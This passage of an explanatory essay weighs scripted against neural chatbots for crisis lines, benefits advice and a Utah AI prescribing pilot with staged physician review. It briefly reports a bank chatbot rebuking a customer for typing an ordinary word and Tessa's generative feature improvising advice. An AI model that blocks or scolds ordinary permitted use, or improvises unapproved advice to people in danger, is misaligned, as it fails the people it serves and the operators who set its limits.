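In crisis support, people who may be in danger should get wording that clinicians have approved and then be connected quickly to a human. A neural model may help to detect danger, especially when someone describes it indirectly, but it should not improvise advice the way Tessa's generative feature did. Scripts need clinical testing too, since giving a hotline number at the wrong moment can interrupt treatment. If no staff are available, the service should tell users at the start instead of promising a handover.

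A crude check can also insult the people it is supposed to protect. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reports that the bank's chatbot reprimanded a customer in January 2025 for using the word "virgin". A banned-word list may have caused this reply, but that is not certain. Such an error is minor at a bank, but at a crisis service the same kind of list could reject words that someone needs to describe an assault.

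### A restricted pilot in Utah

Most companies can't know their error rate before they launch. A pilot in Utah shows how to limit the damage while they find out. On 5 October 2026, with the state's approval, an AI from the company Nolla Health began to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes two restrictions. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and doctors review its decisions in stages:

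| Patients | Review by a physician |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The list of drugs the system can prescribe limits how bad a mistake can be. It might prescribe the wrong cream, but not a dangerous heart drug. As with the approved replies in constrained decoding, every option is acceptable for somebody, and the remaining risk is that the system picks the wrong one or fails to notice that the patient needs something else.

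If doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n formula. After 500 cases without an error, the limit is 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, but not for a treatment that could kill one patient in 200. The staged review therefore makes sense only together with the short list.

The order of the stages also matters. In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad prescription. From the 101st patient on, the doctor can only correct it afterward, and in the last stage may never see it. An airline could use the same plan for refunds. Employees would approve the first few hundred answers, then read every answer after the system sends it, and finally check a sample. The airline should return to the first stage whenever the model or prompt changes.

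### When the script has no answer

Reiter's argument for rules comes from work where accuracy matters most, and it is hard to counter for the final statement of a fact or a promise. If a company can list the possible outcomes, it has little reason to let a model reword them each time, because the savings are small and an occasional error can be serious.

The case against scripts begins with people who get no answer at all. Woebot's rule-based version misunderstood almost a third of its users' problems.

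Counting these people changes the break-even example a great deal. Suppose the two bots answer questions about a benefit worth $2,000, and one in ten people passed to staff gives up in the queue and never claims it. Then 6% of the scripted bot's users lose the benefit, an average loss of $120 per conversation, compared with 2% and $40 for the neural bot. The neural bot therefore saves $80 in lost benefits and $2 in staff costs per conversation. If a false answer also costs someone $2,000, the neural bot could be wrong in up to 82/2,000, or 4.1%, of conversations before the script became the better choice.

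That is a strong argument for neural systems where staff are scarce, but it assumes that the agency can't simply hire more people. If it spent enough on staff to halve the number who give up, the allowable error rate would fall to about 2%, even before counting what the neural bot's smaller queue would save. The argument also assumes that misleading someone is no worse than failing to help them. Many people would disagree, particularly about a government. Someone who receives a confident false "no" has no reason to keep looking, while someone who gives up in a queue knows that they still have no answer and may try again or ask a charity.

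Scripts fail people mainly because they misinterpret the question or do not cover it, while Reiter worries about the wording of the answer. For refunds, a company can address both problems by using a neural model to interpret the question and a template to answer it. This works only partly for benefits advice, because nobody has written all the answers. Where no written answer exists, the company must still choose between occasionally giving a false answer and giving none.
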